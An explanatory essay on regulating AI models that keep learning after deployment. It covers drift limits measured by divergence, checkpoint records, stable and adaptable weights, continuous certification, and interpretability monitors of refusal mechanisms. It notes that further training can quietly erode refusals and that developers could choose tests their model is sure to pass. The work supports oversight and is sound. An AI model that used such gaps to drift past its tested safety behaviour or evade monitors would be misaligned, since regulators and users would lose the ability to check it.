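The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that a deployed model should be required to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined, and be retested if it moves too far. It also wants test reports to include an expiry date. One possible measure of distance is the divergence that researchers already use to predict forgetting, but averaging it over all requests could hide the changes that matter most.

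Suppose that one request in 10,000 asks for malware, and that the model goes from refusing 99 per cent of these requests to refusing 10 per cent. The divergence on those requests is

0.99 log(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.90) ≈ 2.2

Averaged over all requests, this is only 0.0002. Now suppose instead that the model used to begin 60 per cent of its answers with a summary and now does so for 40 per cent. This harmless change affects every request, and its divergence is

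0.60 log(0.60/0.40) + 0.40 log(0.40/0.60) ≈ 0.08

The harmless change scores over 300 times higher. A useful limit would therefore have to measure dangerous requests separately.

The developer can calculate the divergence exactly because it has both sets of weights. An outside tester with ordinary access could ask both versions the same questions and count refusals, but only if the developer kept the old version available and excluded the questions from training.

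### Records of updates

Update logs would record what a model learned from and when. The Initiative expects incidents to become harder to explain when a model keeps learning, because the cause could be its original training, what it learned from users, or a combination. A list of training examples wouldn't identify the cause, since each update combines the effects of many sessions.

Saved checkpoints would be more useful. Suppose a model starts giving dangerous advice during a year of 1,750 releases. An investigator can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half of the year that can't contain the change, and repeat. This takes at most 11 tests, because 2¹¹ = 2,048, and narrows the cause to a single five-hour batch of data. It works only if the fault is reproducible and persists. With continuous updates, the investigator could narrow the cause only to the interval between two saved copies.

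Storage wouldn't be a serious obstacle. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, so a year of checkpoints would need 3.5 petabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, keeping them all would cost $70,000 a month, which is trivial for a frontier developer.

The training data is harder to keep because it contains users' conversations, which they may want to delete. A developer could give an auditor supervised access to the data and publish only the date, test results and general sources of each update. Regulators could build on the FDA's guidance on medical devices, which includes a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024).

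### Stable and adaptable parts

Another proposal is to divide a model into stable parts that hold its safety training and adaptable parts that learn from users. Low-rank adaptation already does something similar by training added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. An auditor could easily confirm that the fixed weights were identical to the tested ones, and the developer could remove the added weights if something went wrong.

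But keeping the original weights unchanged doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. The added weights change the signals passing through the network, so they can make the whole model comply with a request that the original would have refused. In one of Guo and colleagues' models, further training had a similar effect even though the refusal signal survived. Testers would still have to examine the two parts together. The division helps much more with recovering from a failure than with preventing one.

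### Continuous certification

Regulators could also replace a single approval with constant monitoring. The Initiative imagines them tracking a model's behaviour in real time, perhaps through refusal rates, test results and reports of harm. This would reveal gradual change much sooner than an annual audit. However, the developer would supply most of the figures and could choose tests its model was sure to pass.

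A regulator would need its own private tests and the power to run them on any checkpoint. It would also need enough staff to act on the results, because a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 88 of 1,750 harmless releases a year. The regulator could automate most of this work if it repeated each failed test before investigating.

### Monitoring a model's internal mechanisms

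The Initiative's most ambitious proposal is to look inside the model. Interpretability researchers study which features and circuits produce a model's behaviour. If they knew which ones make it refuse harmful requests, a developer could check after each update whether these were still intact.

This could be faster than testing behaviour. If 50 features produced refusals, a program could check those 50 instead of trying a vast number of prompts, and it might find damage before the model's answers changed. But current methods mostly describe a network at one moment, and researchers lack mature ways to follow a feature through millions of updates. A monitor would also have to watch the mechanisms that compete with refusal, because in Guo and colleagues' model the refusal mechanism was still connected but the competing ones had become too strong for it.

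Outsiders would find such monitors the hardest of the proposed safeguards to check. Anyone can ask a model a question and see whether it refuses, but checking its internal activity requires access to the weights and to tools that the developer may have built in-house. Until the methods mature, a developer could at most use an internal monitor to identify checkpoints that need a closer look, and a regulator would still have to rely on testing the model's behavior.
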